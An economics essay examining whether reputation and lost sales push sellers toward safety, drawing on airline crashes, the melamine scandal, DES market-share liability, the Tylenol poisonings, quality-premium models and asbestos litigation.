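To measure demand, Borenstein and Zimmerman compared each airline's actual traffic with an estimate of what it would normally have been. From 1960 to 1977, when the federal government controlled fares and routes, a fatal crash made virtually no difference. In the 13 crashes they studied from 1978 to 1985, after deregulation began, the airline lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic over four months. Most of the loss came in the first two months, and the estimates were at best marginally statistically significant.

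These results are hard to reconcile with the share prices. The drop in traffic implies that airlines lost more than $100 million in revenue on average, several times the fall in their market value, although this estimate is extremely uncertain. The airlines that lost the most revenue were not the ones whose shares fell furthest. Rivals gained almost nothing. After the eight largest crashes, which each killed at least 100 people, rivals' traffic may have risen by 1% for a month, but their share prices did not move.

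Taken literally, this means that most passengers who avoided the airline didn't fly at all, which Rose doubted. If they did stay at home, the careless airline lost their fares, but its more careful rivals gained nothing from being careful. Scheraga and Ornstein were more sceptical in *Market forces and airline safety*. They found that airline share prices moved a lot after accidents, but attributed this to people using the shares as short-term investments, and concluded that the price movements gave airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

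### The DC-10 and the safety rules

A plane's manufacturer, as well as the airline, can be at fault for a crash. On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. Suspicion fell at first on the plane's design, and its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its value, or $100 million, within four days. It lost another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew the DC-10's certificate and grounded the whole fleet.

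New information then suggested that the likely cause was improper maintenance, and McDonnell Douglas's shares recovered some of their losses, though it is unclear how much. The economist Andrew Chalk found that the company was still down 14% to 22% at various dates that July. When Gordon Karels tried to reproduce this, his results ranged from a gain of 1% to a loss of 21%, and none was statistically significant.

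When the FAA announced the grounding, American's shares fell by 5.3%. Shares of other airlines with DC-10s, which had nothing to do with the crash, fell by 2.9%, while those of airlines without DC-10s were unaffected. Airlines with DC-10s were losing the use of those planes, whatever passengers thought of them. Rose therefore argued that investors in 1979 may have been responding more to the FAA's orders than to any damage to reputation.

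Passengers showed little lasting reaction to the type of plane. A comparison of 18 routes in the six months before and after the Chicago crash found no systematic avoidance of DC-10s. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one in three passengers avoided the model in the first two weeks, but bookings returned to within 10% of their earlier level in eight weeks. Although early reports blamed the design of the plane's hydraulics, McDonnell Douglas's shares moved roughly in line with the market.

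All these studies describe an industry with extensive safety regulation. Deregulation ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of fares and routes but, as the Cato Institute pointed out, left the FAA in place. Passengers who know that every airline must meet minimum standards have less reason to think that an airline is dangerous because it had a crash. Even an optimally safe airline will sometimes have an accident, so they may learn little from a single crash. Rose observed that a weak response from passengers could therefore mean either that airlines fear for their reputations so much that they never skimp on safety, or that passengers are so inattentive that reputation hardly matters.

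Evidence suggests that tighter federal rules made commuter airlines safer, but it is not conclusive. In the late 1970s, the FAA tightened its requirements for pilots, training and maintenance on these airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. Deaths per passenger carried fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because there were fewer accidents from equipment failure, pilot error and weather. But the risk of dying on a domestic jet flight also fell, from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86, so the new commuter rules may not explain the whole decline.

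The rules also left airlines some choice over how safe to be. Rose had earlier studied 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that when an airline's operating margin rose by five percentage points, its fatal accident rate was more than 15% lower the next year. The link between profit and safety was clearest for small and mid-sized airlines. Rose suggested this might be because the public knows more about the largest airlines, or because the FAA watches them more closely.

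Publicity helps make an investigator's findings useful to buyers. In the year to September 1989, the *New York Times* ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets, or 138 for every 1,000 deaths, compared with 0.02 for every 1,000 cancer deaths.

### Melamine and shared blame

Melamine is an industrial chemical that can make watered-down milk appear to contain more protein. In December 2007, Chinese dairies began receiving complaints that infant formula was making babies ill, according to *A case study of melamine as a counterfeit food product additive*. By June 2008, reports of kidney stones in children were common, and most involved specific brands. Shortly before the Beijing Olympics that August, inspectors found melamine in milk powder at the dairy company Sanlu. The scandal became public in September, and further inspections found melamine at other firms.

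Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, combined the inspection results with export records. Contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84% relative to the national industry trend. The effect on other dairy exporters was 64% as large, which implies a fall of about 54%. Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than firms they had never inspected.

The inspectors had traced the contamination, but this did little to help the firms they cleared. Some foreign buyers probably never learned who was responsible, since Chinese news reports usually listed every contaminated firm and foreign reports usually did not. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues found smaller spillovers in countries where people were better informed about who was involved. Other buyers may have heard the results but not believed them, because they came from a government whose oversight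 had just failed. New exporters suffered more than established ones, whose customers had a longer record to judge by.

Both buyers and regulation contributed to the decline. Some countries banned Chinese dairy products, but the contaminated firms also lost heavily in countries without bans.

Shared blame weakens each firm's reason to be careful. Suppose a dairy expects a scandal in its industry and has $100 of export revenue at stake, all of it profit. If buyers could tell firms apart, a contaminated dairy would lose $84 and a clean one nothing, so staying clean would be worth $84. But on Bai and colleagues' figures, the clean dairy loses $54 anyway, so staying clean is worth only $30. A $50 testing programme would pay for itself in the first case but not in the second. The firm that causes the scandal also has no reason to count the $54 each clean competitor loses.

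Buyers can blame a whole group of firms even when the culprit is well known. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimate in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that after Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015, other German carmakers' annual sales fell by 34.6%, and the value buyers placed on each of their cars fell by an average of $2,057. Blaming the group can be rational if firms share suppliers or working habits, because one firm's misconduct is then some evidence about the others. But an innocent firm still loses sales over something it could not have prevented.

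A shared reputation can sometimes improve quality. *The Economics of Collective Brands* presents a model in which a common label, such as a regional name for food, can encourage producers to invest more efficiently in quality. A small producer may sell too little for buyers to learn its record, but they can learn the label's. However, producers who share a label can often decide who uses it, whereas a Chinese dairy had no say over who else exported milk from China.

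### DES and market-share liability

Tracing a harm to a seller requires an identifiable product, a known cause, and an investigator buyers trust. Air crashes usually meet all three conditions. Many foreign buyers of Chinese milk had heard from no investigator, or from none they trusted. In the DES cases, nobody could identify whose product had harmed the victims.

DES, or diethylstilbestrol, is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. Doctors prescribed it to prevent miscarriage, and between 1.5 million and 3 million American women took it during pregnancy. It can cause cancer of the vagina and cervix in their daughters, which appears at least 10 or 12 years after exposure. In 1971, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered makers to stop selling it for preventing miscarriage.

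All the makers of DES had to use the same published formula. Doctors usually prescribed the drug by its generic name, and pharmacists supplied whichever brand they had in stock. The makers sold to wholesalers and kept no record of who took their pills. A company that had tested DES more carefully or printed a stronger warning could therefore have expected little reward from patients, who often didn't know whose pills they were taking. DES also failed to meet conditions other than attribution, because the cancer appeared after a delay and struck the buyers' daughters.

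Courts normally require a victim to prove which company's product caused the injury, and nearly all the early DES cases they decided failed on this point. The California Supreme Court changed the rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had developed a bladder tumour and could not name the maker of the DES her mother had taken.

Sindell's lawyers relied first on an earlier case in which two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and one hit him in the eye. Neither hunter could prove that the shot wasn't his, so the court held both responsible. But both hunters were in court, while Sindell's appeal involved only five of some 200 makers, and the company responsible might not have been among them. The judges also found no sign that the makers had agreed to avoid testing or warnings. They declined to hold the whole industry responsible for its common safety standards,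 partly because the FDA had suggested or imposed many of them.

The court instead created market-share liability, by four votes to three. A victim must sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each maker then pays the same share of the damages as it had of the market, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it hadn't made DES until after she was born.

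Suppose three companies sold all the DES and 100 victims each win $100,000:

| Maker | Market share | Total bill if victims can identify the maker | Total bill under market-share liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50 × $100,000 = $5 million | 100 × $50,000 = $5 million |
| B | 30% | 30 × $100,000 = $3 million | 100 × $30,000 = $3 million |
| C | 20% | 20 × $100,000 = $2 million | 100 × $20,000 = $2 million |

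Each company pays as much in total as it would if every victim could identify who made the pills her mother took, but in smaller amounts to more people. The court took this reasoning from an article in the *Fordham Law Review*. Without market-share liability, all three companies would usually have paid nothing.

The main objection is that companies must pay people whom they probably did not harm. In the example, C pays all 100 victims, even though there is an 80% chance in each case that another company made the pills. Justice Frank Richardson argued in dissent that this abandoned the basic requirement that a defendant's conduct caused the plaintiff's injury. The majority answered that each company's total payments would roughly match the harm its own pills had done. That is a good answer if the aim is to make companies pay for the harm they cause, but it does not address Richardson's point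 about fairness in an individual case.

The answer also depends on knowing the market shares. The companies said no such figures existed, and that doctors had prescribed DES for other purposes too. The majority accepted that the shares would be approximate. Richardson added that companies within reach of California's courts might have to pay for those that were not, and that holding companies liable decades after the FDA had approved a drug would discourage them from selling new ones.

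Market-share liability has another weakness when products differ. Suppose A could have halved the risk from its pills. Victims would have fallen from 100 to 75 and total damages from $10 million to $7.5 million, but A would still have paid half, or $3.75 million instead of $5 million. It would have prevented $2.5 million of harm and saved only $1.25 million. A company with 5% of the market would save only 5% of the harm it prevented, so it would have even less reason to take care than the clean dairy had.

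This matters less for DES, because the formula was fixed. A company's main choices were whether to sell the drug for use in pregnancy, how thoroughly to test it and what warnings to give. A company that expected courts to impose damages later could have avoided its share altogether by ending sales for use in pregnancy.

The rule also affects whether companies want their products to be identifiable. Under the ordinary rule, a DES maker that stamped its name on every pill would mainly have made itself easier to sue. Under market-share liability, a company with distinctive pills can avoid paying for harm from pills it did not make, so a maker that believes its pills are safer than its rivals' has a reason to mark them.

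## Tylenol, other damaged brands and the value of returning customers

Patients who took DES often didn't know who made their pills, whereas buyers of Tylenol, a painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, asked for it by name. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide, and most of the brand's customers stopped buying it within weeks. The case became a standard example of the repeat-purchase condition because Johnson & Johnson had so many future sales to lose. It fits the theory less well than its fame suggests, since there was nothing wrong with the medicine itself.

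### Seven deaths and a new package

Shortly before the poisonings, Tylenol had 35% of the $1 billion American painkiller market. According to Fortune's *The Fight to Save Tylenol* (1982), it had brought in about 7% of Johnson & Johnson's worldwide sales and 15% to 20% of its profits the year before.

The first victim, a 12-year-old girl, died on 29 September. The killer, whom the police never identified, had apparently tampered with the capsules after they reached the shops. Johnson & Johnson stopped its television advertising and recalled 31 million bottles, worth more than $100 million at retail prices according to Retro Report. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% according to Polinsky and Shavell, or from 37% to 7% according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). If that drop had lasted and Tylenol's profits had fallen in proportion, the company would have lost between an eighth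 and a sixth of its total profit.

On 11 November, 43 days after the first deaths, Johnson & Johnson unveiled a package with three seals: a glued box, a plastic band around the bottle's neck and foil across its mouth. It also gave away millions of bottles. The whole campaign cost more than $100 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*. By Christmas, Tylenol had recovered to 24% of the market, and it went on to regain its lead. Its share exceeded 30% within a year, according to *How Johnson & Johnson Saved Tylenol*, an account by the marketing site Media Shower.

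The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Cyanide, Tylenol and How Free Markets Make You Safer* presents the new package as proof that markets supply safety. The speed of the change supports this, since the company had an obvious commercial reason to win back its customers. But the crisis also led to regulation. Pharmacy Times' *Changes in the Law Result From OTC Drug Product Tampering* describes how Congress made tampering with consumer products a federal crime and the Food and Drug Administration set packaging standards for nonprescription medicines. Customer demand alone therefore doesn't explain the seals on every other brand. The threat of lawsuits over packages that were easy to tamper with may also have contributed.

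### How large the premium must be

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the prospect of future sales is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers care only about money. In their model, buyers can't tell before paying whether a product is better than some minimum quality, but they know who sold it and share everything they learn. A seller who cheats one customer therefore loses all of them from the next period on.

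Even when buyers are this well connected, sellers will cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost. Suppose the guard on the $50 tool from the earlier example is hidden inside the casing. A seller that charges $56 and fits the $6 guard never makes a profit. If it leaves the guard out, it makes $6 on each tool and then loses customers it made no profit on before. Buyers can work this out, so they won't pay $56, and the guarded tool disappears from the market.

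An honest seller therefore needs a margin above cost, or quality premium. Call it *m* dollars per tool, and suppose each customer buys one tool a year. The seller collects this year's premium whether it cheats or not. By cheating, it saves $6 now but gives up *m* next year and in every later year. At an interest rate *r*, that lost income is worth

*m*/(1 + *r*) + *m*/(1 + *r*)² + … = *m*/*r*

today. The seller stays honest if *m*/*r* is at least $6, which means that *m* must be at least 6*r*. At 10% interest the premium is $0.60 and the price is $56.60. Buyers still gain, because their full price, including $10 of expected harm, is $66.60 instead of the $70 they would face without the guard.

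This assumes that a cheating seller sells no more than usual in its final year. In Klein and Leffler's full model, the cheat expands its sales, because each unguarded tool sold at the guarded price brings in an extra $6. If it could sell two tools for every one it normally sold, it would make 2(*m* + 6) and then nothing, while an honest seller would make *m* this year and keep a stream of income worth 10*m*. The premium would then have to be at least $1.33. If the cheat could sell eleven times its normal output, no premium would be high enough to deter it. Klein and Leffler considered such cases exceptional, since production costs usually rise steeply long before a firm expands that much.

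The time between purchases matters more. If customers replace the tool every five years, losing them doesn't reduce the seller's sales until five years later. Interest at 10% a year comes to 61% over that time, so the premium rises to $3.66 per tool. With six years between purchases, it is $4.63. But the guard is worth only $4 more to the buyer than it costs, so buyers would then do better to accept the unguarded tool. Slow detection raises the premium in the same way.

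A seller that is about to close has no future sales to protect. If buyers know the closing date, they won't pay a premium in the last year. That gives the seller no reason to be honest in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. Klein and Leffler conclude that reputation can work for firms with limited lives only if buyers don't know a date by which the firm will have closed.

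### Why competition does not remove the premium

Competition does not push the price below $56.60, even though sellers make a profit of $0.60 on every tool. If a rival offered a guarded tool for $56.30, its premium of $0.30 a year would be worth only $3, less than the $6 it would save by leaving out the guard. Buyers who understand the rival's costs would expect it to cheat and would refuse to buy.

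In Klein and Leffler's model, rivals instead compete by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. They keep spending until the outlay reaches $6 for each yearly customer. The premium is then a normal return on that investment, which works like collateral because the firm loses it if it cheats. Advertising can reassure buyers even when it contains no information about the product, because heavy spending suggests that the firm earns a premium it would not want to lose.

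Shapiro (1980) reached the same figure in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, using a model of how firms build reputations that he developed into a journal article in 1983. Buyers judge a firm by what it sold last time. A newcomer has no record, so buyers will pay it only $50, whether or not its tool has the guard. If the newcomer fits the guard, it loses $6 on its first tool. From the second year it earns $0.60 a year, and those later earnings are worth exactly $6, so it makes no profit overall. A firm that plans to sell one unguarded tool and leave the market also makes no profit.

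A well-known brand's high profits may therefore only repay what it once spent to become trusted. Shapiro warns that if accountants leave reputation out of a firm's assets, its rate of return will look too high, and the firm may appear to have market power it lacks.

Regulation can also lower the price premium needed to deter cheating. If the law required a partial guard costing $3, a cheating seller could save only the other $3, and the premium would fall to $0.30. In Shapiro's model, such a standard benefits buyers who want high quality and harms those who would have chosen the cheapest product. The best standard is strict enough to remove some products that fully informed people would have bought.

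Both models assume that buyers learn more than they realistically would. In Klein and Leffler's model, every customer knows by the next period that a seller has cheated. But a missing safety guard would become apparent only through accidents, which are rare. Shapiro mentions safety features as an example of qualities that are hard to detect even after purchase.

### Recalls and share prices

Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, used the poisonings to test Klein and Leffler's theory. Johnson & Johnson's stock-market losses in 1982 were far larger than its direct costs and the losses it shared with other makers of painkillers. Mitchell took this as evidence that a brand name works as collateral. Tylenol was poisoned again in 1986, and other painkillers suffered similar attacks, but of these later cases only Tylenol's brought significant stock-market losses.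 Tylenol had regained its place as the leading brand by then, while the others had much less to lose.

The size of Johnson & Johnson's losses fits the theory, but the theory assumes that customers abandon a seller because it cheated them, and Johnson & Johnson had supplied the medicine it promised. Alan Hilburg, who advised the company on public relations, told Retro Report that it had lost people's trust because its packaging had let the poison in. On that view, customers were reacting to a real weakness in the product, though most other brands shared it. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence* notes that few nonprescription medicines had seals that would reveal tampering.

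Recalls are a better test, since they usually follow a fault in the maker's own product. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) ran event studies of drug and car recalls, including 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981. They found that the makers' shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the recall, such as repairing or destroying the faulty goods, and that competitors' shareholders lost money too. But Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls in an article of the same name and found little evidence of significant losses.

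Later research has mostly found losses, often small ones. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 American recalls from 1990 to 2014 and reports statistically significant falls in share prices when they were announced. With so many recalls, even a small average fall would be detectable. Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls* describes research that found an average drop in share price of 0.63% within five days, or 1.15% when the recall involved a health hazard.

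The studies also disagree about rivals. In the larger and more recent sample, competitors' shares rose for a short time, while Jarrell and Peltzman found that competitors' shares fell. Customers who move to a rival reward it for being more careful, but if they avoid the whole industry, careful firms lose sales too, as the clean Chinese dairies did.

### Marked watermelons

Share prices don't show whether fear of losing customers made a seller more careful. Jie Bai, one of the three economists who studied the dairy scandal, tested this directly in *Melons as Lemons*, a field experiment with watermelon sellers in a large Chinese city.

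Sellers could judge a melon's sweetness much better than their customers could, yet they didn't sort or price melons by it. Bai chose 40 of 60 local markets at random and gave the sellers there a way to brand their best melons. Some received stickers, a familiar label that counterfeiters often copied. Others had a label cut into the rind by laser, which was new and hard to fake. Sellers with the laser label supplied sweeter melons and made higher profits. Stickers had much less effect, because buyers were slow to trust them. When Bai withdrew the lasers, quality returned to its earlier level.

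The sellers had evidently known how to provide better melons all along, and did so once customers could recognise the good ones and come back for more. But Bai estimates that the extra profit was too small to cover the fixed cost of the laser for a single small seller. A reputation for quality could have paid for itself, but no seller was large enough to build one. Such a reputation is harder to build for safety than for sweetness, which a customer can taste the same day.

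### The dispute over widely sold products

Large companies don't have the watermelon sellers' problem, and Polinsky and Shavell argue that market forces are strongest for the products such companies sell. A firm with high sales has more to lose from a scare. News of a danger also spreads quickly. They estimate that the ten most widely read American newspapers published 2,800 articles on product safety in 2009. As evidence that buyers respond, they list products whose sales collapsed:

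| Product | What buyers heard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Odwalla juice, 1996 | Bacteria had killed one person and made about 60 ill | Sales fell 90% |
| Audi cars, mid-1980s | The cars could accelerate suddenly | US sales fell 69% |
| Suzuki Samurai, 1988 | A consumer magazine called it unsafe to drive | Sales fell 63% |
| Firestone tyres | The company had recalled tyres | Worldwide sales fell 50% |
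| Perrier water in Britain | It contained benzene | Market share fell from 32% to 17% in a month |
| Gerber baby food, 1986 | There was glass in some of its peaches | Market share fell from 72% to 52% |

Polinsky and Shavell make exceptions for harm that is small, rare, delayed or hard to trace, but they also allow that market forces can sometimes protect a small seller's customers. They suggest that customers of a neighbourhood restaurant would soon hear about frequent food poisoning there. In Los Angeles, however, restaurants' revenue did not respond to changes in their hygiene scores until the county posted grades in their windows.

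They also cite the policy researcher John Graham, who studied five vehicle safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a crash. Graham concluded that manufacturers had acted mainly to protect their reputations and in response to pressure from regulators. Ford modified older Pintos that the new federal standard did not cover, even though a court might have treated this as an admission of guilt. Lawsuits against makers of the combined vaccine that protects against whooping cough rose from about two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, but the vaccine became no safer.

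In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, the law professors Goldberg and Zipursky replied that a few anecdotes about lost sales could not show that markets work. They accused Polinsky and Shavell of demanding statistical proof that liability makes products safer while accepting much weaker evidence that market forces do. They also questioned whether Tylenol belonged on the list, since the public was reacting to a crime.

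Their most important objection is that buyers learn about a danger gradually, often because people have been hurt. Defective Firestone tyres had probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Lawsuits can also reveal dangers, so the market's response might be weaker if injured people could not sue. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study in which George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives at large firms and found that liability influenced product design more than either regulation or concern for reputation did.

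Polinsky and Shavell, in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, answered that they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They argued that liability adds only the benefits that market forces and regulation have not already provided, and that these are often too small to justify its legal costs. They said their critics had ignored those costs. They also distrusted interviews with executives, noting that two national business surveys in consecutive years had reached very different conclusions about how liability affected firms. Goldberg and Zipursky had called the sales figures anecdotes but had not disputed their accuracy.

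The sales figures may well be accurate, but they mostly describe what happened after buyers heard of a danger. Polinsky and Shavell have stronger evidence in the accident statistics, where researchers found no measurable benefit from the growth of liability. But as noted in the first section, those statistics can't separate the effect of buyers from that of regulators. Graham's case studies have the same problem, since Ford faced bad publicity and a federal investigation at the same time.

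### Whether lost sales make sellers careful beforehand

A seller deciding whether to take a precaution has to consider both the size of a possible scandal and how much the precaution reduces the chance of one. Suppose a firm sells 100,000 tools a year. Guards would cost it $600,000 and prevent $1 million of harm, and a scandal over injuries would cost it $10 million in future profits. The guards pay for themselves only if they cut the yearly chance of a scandal by at least six percentage points.

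If reporters seldom connect injuries with a missing guard, the cut might be only two points. The guards would then save the firm an expected $200,000, and it would leave them off. If a scandal did break, an economist would correctly record a loss of $10 million, ten times the yearly harm the guards would have prevented. But that loss had been too unlikely beforehand to make the firm careful.

The penalty can also be too large. If the guards cut the chance of a scandal by 12 percentage points, they would save the firm $1.2 million, so it would be willing to spend up to that much to prevent $1 million of harm. Sales can even collapse when the maker is not at fault, as Audi's did after reports of sudden acceleration that a government study later blamed on drivers. More care in the factory would not have prevented that scare, though a different design might have, by making the drivers' mistake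 less likely.

Counting scandals also misses the cases where deterrence succeeds, because a firm so afraid of losing customers that it never cuts corners will not appear in a list of damaged brands.

Managers must also anticipate the danger. In *The Rationale for Regulation*, Marcus and Bromiley (1988) considered shareholder losses under different assumptions about how managers think, which event studies do not do. An executive who believes a scandal is impossible, or who expects to leave the company before one breaks, has little reason to spend money on preventing it.

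Before 1982, Tylenol was the country's leading painkiller and earned a large part of Johnson & Johnson's profits, so few brands had more to lose. Yet the company sold the capsules without the seals it was able to introduce within weeks of the poisoning deaths that year. That decision may have been reasonable if nobody had thought such an attack likely, but we can't judge whether it was from the later loss of sales.

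Studies that measure care before anything goes wrong provide better evidence. Chain restaurants in Los Angeles, which had more customers to lose than independents, were cleaner even before the county posted grades, and the sellers in Bai's study supplied sweeter melons once buyers could recognise them. Both findings suggest that the prospect of repeat business can improve quality in advance. Neither involved a hazard as rare as cyanide in a capsule, which customers had never had reason to look for.

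## Asbestos and harm that appears decades later

Cyanide acts so fast that the public learned of the danger in Tylenol capsules almost at once, and sales collapsed within weeks. Asbestos, a mineral fibre used in ships and buildings for insulation and fireproofing, usually takes 20 to 40 years to make someone ill. American producers had evidence by the 1930s that its dust was disabling workers, but the country's use of asbestos did not peak until 1974. Lawsuits eventually bankrupted Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, and dozens of other companies.

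### What the producers knew

Asbestos dust causes asbestosis, lung scarring that makes breathing difficult, and mesothelioma, a quickly fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. It also causes lung cancer, as smoking does. In the 1920s, British medical journals described asbestosis, and life insurers in the United States and Canada stopped selling policies to asbestos workers, as the economist White recounts in *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts*. Britain began regulating the industry's safety in 1931. Safer substitutes for many uses of asbestos already existed in the 1930s.

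Johns-Manville's executives tried to limit what other people could learn about asbestos. Calhoun and Hiller's *Coping with Insidious Injuries* quotes a 1935 letter in which the company's general counsel, Vandiver Brown, told the head of the second-largest producer that asbestosis should receive "the minimum of publicity". The firms repeatedly kept unfavourable findings out of the trade journal *Asbestos*, which their customers read. They also paid for research at the Saranac Laboratories in New York State, under a contract that let them decide whether to publish the results. Studies that did appear in the 1950s stressed that asbestosis did not cause cancer, which obscured the link researchers had found between cancer and asbestos itself.

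According to White, Johns-Manville medically examined its workers but did not tell those with asbestosis that they had it, because it wanted to limit the number of compensation claims. American consumption of asbestos rose from 100,000 tonnes in 1932 to 700,000 in 1951.

The producers lost control of the evidence in 1964, when Irving Selikoff of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine began publishing independent studies of insulation workers. One study followed 370 men who had belonged to the insulators' union in 1942. Between 1963 and 1968, 113 of them died, compared with an expected 60. Lung cancer killed 28, compared with an expected 2.5. Johns-Manville put its first warnings on asbestos insulation in 1964, but annual asbestos consumption did not peak until 1974, at 750,000 tonnes.

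### Whether anybody could have known

Weeks after Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, the law professor Richard Epstein argued in *Manville* that asbestos producers could not have suspected the risks they were running. He accepted that doctors had established the link between asbestos and asbestosis by the 1930s. But they did not establish the link with lung cancer until between 1955 and 1960, or with mesothelioma until the mid-1960s.

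Epstein's better point is that early studies accepted dust levels perhaps 50 to 100 times higher than those that experts considered safe in 1982. A 1938 study of asbestos textile factories concluded that new cases of asbestosis probably would not appear if factories kept dust below 5 million particles per cubic foot. A 1946 study of naval shipyards concluded that covering pipes with asbestos was not a dangerous occupation.

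The delay before the disease appears helps explain the mistake. Selikoff pointed out that 95% of the shipyard workers in the 1946 study had been in the trade for less than ten years, so most would have seemed healthy even if the work later killed them. An executive who read the study in good faith could have found it reassuring.

That defence covers mesothelioma until about 1960 and some underestimate of the danger until Selikoff's work, but not the producers' silence about asbestosis. A producer that relied on the 1938 study had good reason to tell customers about the dust limit, since insulation contractors could hardly follow a limit they did not know about. The producers gave no such warning for another 26 years. They had also arranged to suppress research they disliked, so they were partly responsible for the uncertainty that Epstein cites in their defence.

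### Buyers who did not breathe the dust

Many of the victims worked for firms that bought asbestos, such as shipyards and building contractors, and breathed the dust from material their employers had chosen. The danger becomes part of the full price to such a firm only if it raises the firm's labour costs.

Wages could have made asbestos more expensive to use, because workers who know that a job may kill them can demand more pay or go elsewhere. But insulation workers could not bargain over a disease that they had not heard of and would not develop for decades. The life insurers had noticed the danger in the 1920s, and the market response was their refusal to sell policies. This evidently did not raise the cost of using asbestos enough to stop consumption from growing sevenfold over the next few decades.

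Workers' compensation was the other possible route. Under these state programmes, employers paid into a fund for injured workers, and those whose workers claimed more paid more. In principle, a shipyard that used asbestos carelessly would have seen its payments rise. But White explains that workers often left their jobs without knowing they were ill, and that short time limits on claims excluded others. Producers had lobbied for low payments and strict eligibility rules. Even in 1969, after several states had relaxed their time limits, Johns-Manville paid less than $1 million to 285 employees with severe asbestosis, or about $3,500 each.

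One large buyer, the federal government, did have some warning from its own early research on asbestos, but it did little to carry out the recommendations for greater care. Calhoun and Hiller report that about half of all workers with intense exposure had worked in shipyards that the government owned or controlled, mostly during the Second World War. The government later accepted liability only for people it had employed directly, not for its contractors' employees.

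Regulators did little to make up for the missing signals. White describes the scattered federal and state safety programmes of the 1950s and 1960s as mostly voluntary. Some building codes required asbestos in the ventilation systems of commercial buildings, and these systems blew fibres through the rooms as the insulation aged. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which Congress created in 1970, soon set a limit of five fibres per cubic centimetre of air, to fall to two in 1976. At the lower limit, a worker would still inhale 10 million fibres in an eight-hour day.

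### The premium that slow detection requires

Even if buyers had cared about asbestos disease as much as if it were their own, they would still have needed a reason to trust a seller who claimed to have made its product safe. In Klein and Leffler's model, that reason is a price premium that the seller would lose if buyers caught it cheating. The following arithmetic, which is not from their paper, illustrates how their condition extends to cheating that takes years to discover.

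A seller can save *c* dollars a year by leaving out a hidden precaution, and buyers discover this after *T* years. Until then, the seller keeps both the saving and the yearly premium, *m*. From year *T* onwards it loses the premium. At an interest rate *r*, the savings are worth

*c*[1 + 1/(1 + *r*) + … + 1/(1 + *r*)^(*T* − 1)] = *c* × [(1 + *r*)/*r*] × [1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*]

today, and the lost premiums are worth

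*m* × [(1 + *r*)/*r*] × 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*.

Honesty pays if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means that

*m* ≥ *c* × [(1 + *r*)^*T* − 1].

With the $6 guard from the earlier example, one tool per customer per year and a steady volume of sales, the required premium per tool is:

| Years until discovery | Premium at 10% interest | Premium at 3% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60 | $0.18 |
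| 5 | $3.66 | $0.96 |
| 10 | $9.56 | $2.06 |
| 20 | $34.36 | $4.84 |
| 30 | $98.70 | $8.56 |

Buyers gain from the guard only if the premium is less than $4. At 10% interest, that rules out any delay longer than five years. At 3%, the limit is 17 years, still shorter than the usual delay for asbestos disease.

Some precautions are worth much more relative to their cost than the guard is, so buyers could pay a larger premium for them. But with 10% interest and a 30-year delay, a precaution would have to be worth more than 17 times its cost for the market to supply it. Buyers would also have to believe that the seller expected to be in business 30 years later.

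### The lawsuits and Johns-Manville's bankruptcy

Workers' compensation generally prevented employees from suing their employer, but an insulation worker could still sue the company that made the insulation. A federal appeals court upheld such a claim against asbestos manufacturers for the first time in *Borel v. Fibreboard* in 1973. New lawsuits against Johns-Manville rose from 159 in 1976 to 792 in 1978.

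In 1977 a lawyer for the victims found the executives' letters from the 1930s, which made it much harder for the company to argue that it had lacked evidence of the danger before 1964. Juries began to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant. Insurance often does not cover these damages.

Johns-Manville's insurers had also refused to renew their policies in 1976 because they could not estimate future claims. The value of its older policies was uncertain because courts disagreed about whether an asbestos injury legally occurred when a worker inhaled the dust or when the disease appeared. On the first view, the companies that had insured Johns-Manville in the 1930s and 1940s owed the money, while on the second, Johns-Manville itself would have to pay for every disease that appeared after 1976. It sued 27 insurers while paying its own legal bills.

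The company filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, though it was still profitable and had reported $2.3 billion in assets at the end of 1981. But Epstein estimated its net worth before asbestos claims at just over $1 billion and, conservatively, the present cost of all current and future claims at more than $2 billion. Under a plan a court approved in 1986, a trust for the victims was to receive at least half of the company's shares and pay out $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

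The research organisation RAND reported in 2005 that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 defendants. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion, of which claimants received only about $30 billion after both sides' legal costs. At least 73 companies facing substantial numbers of claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004: one in 1976, 19 in the 1980s, 17 in the 1990s and 36 from 2000 onwards.

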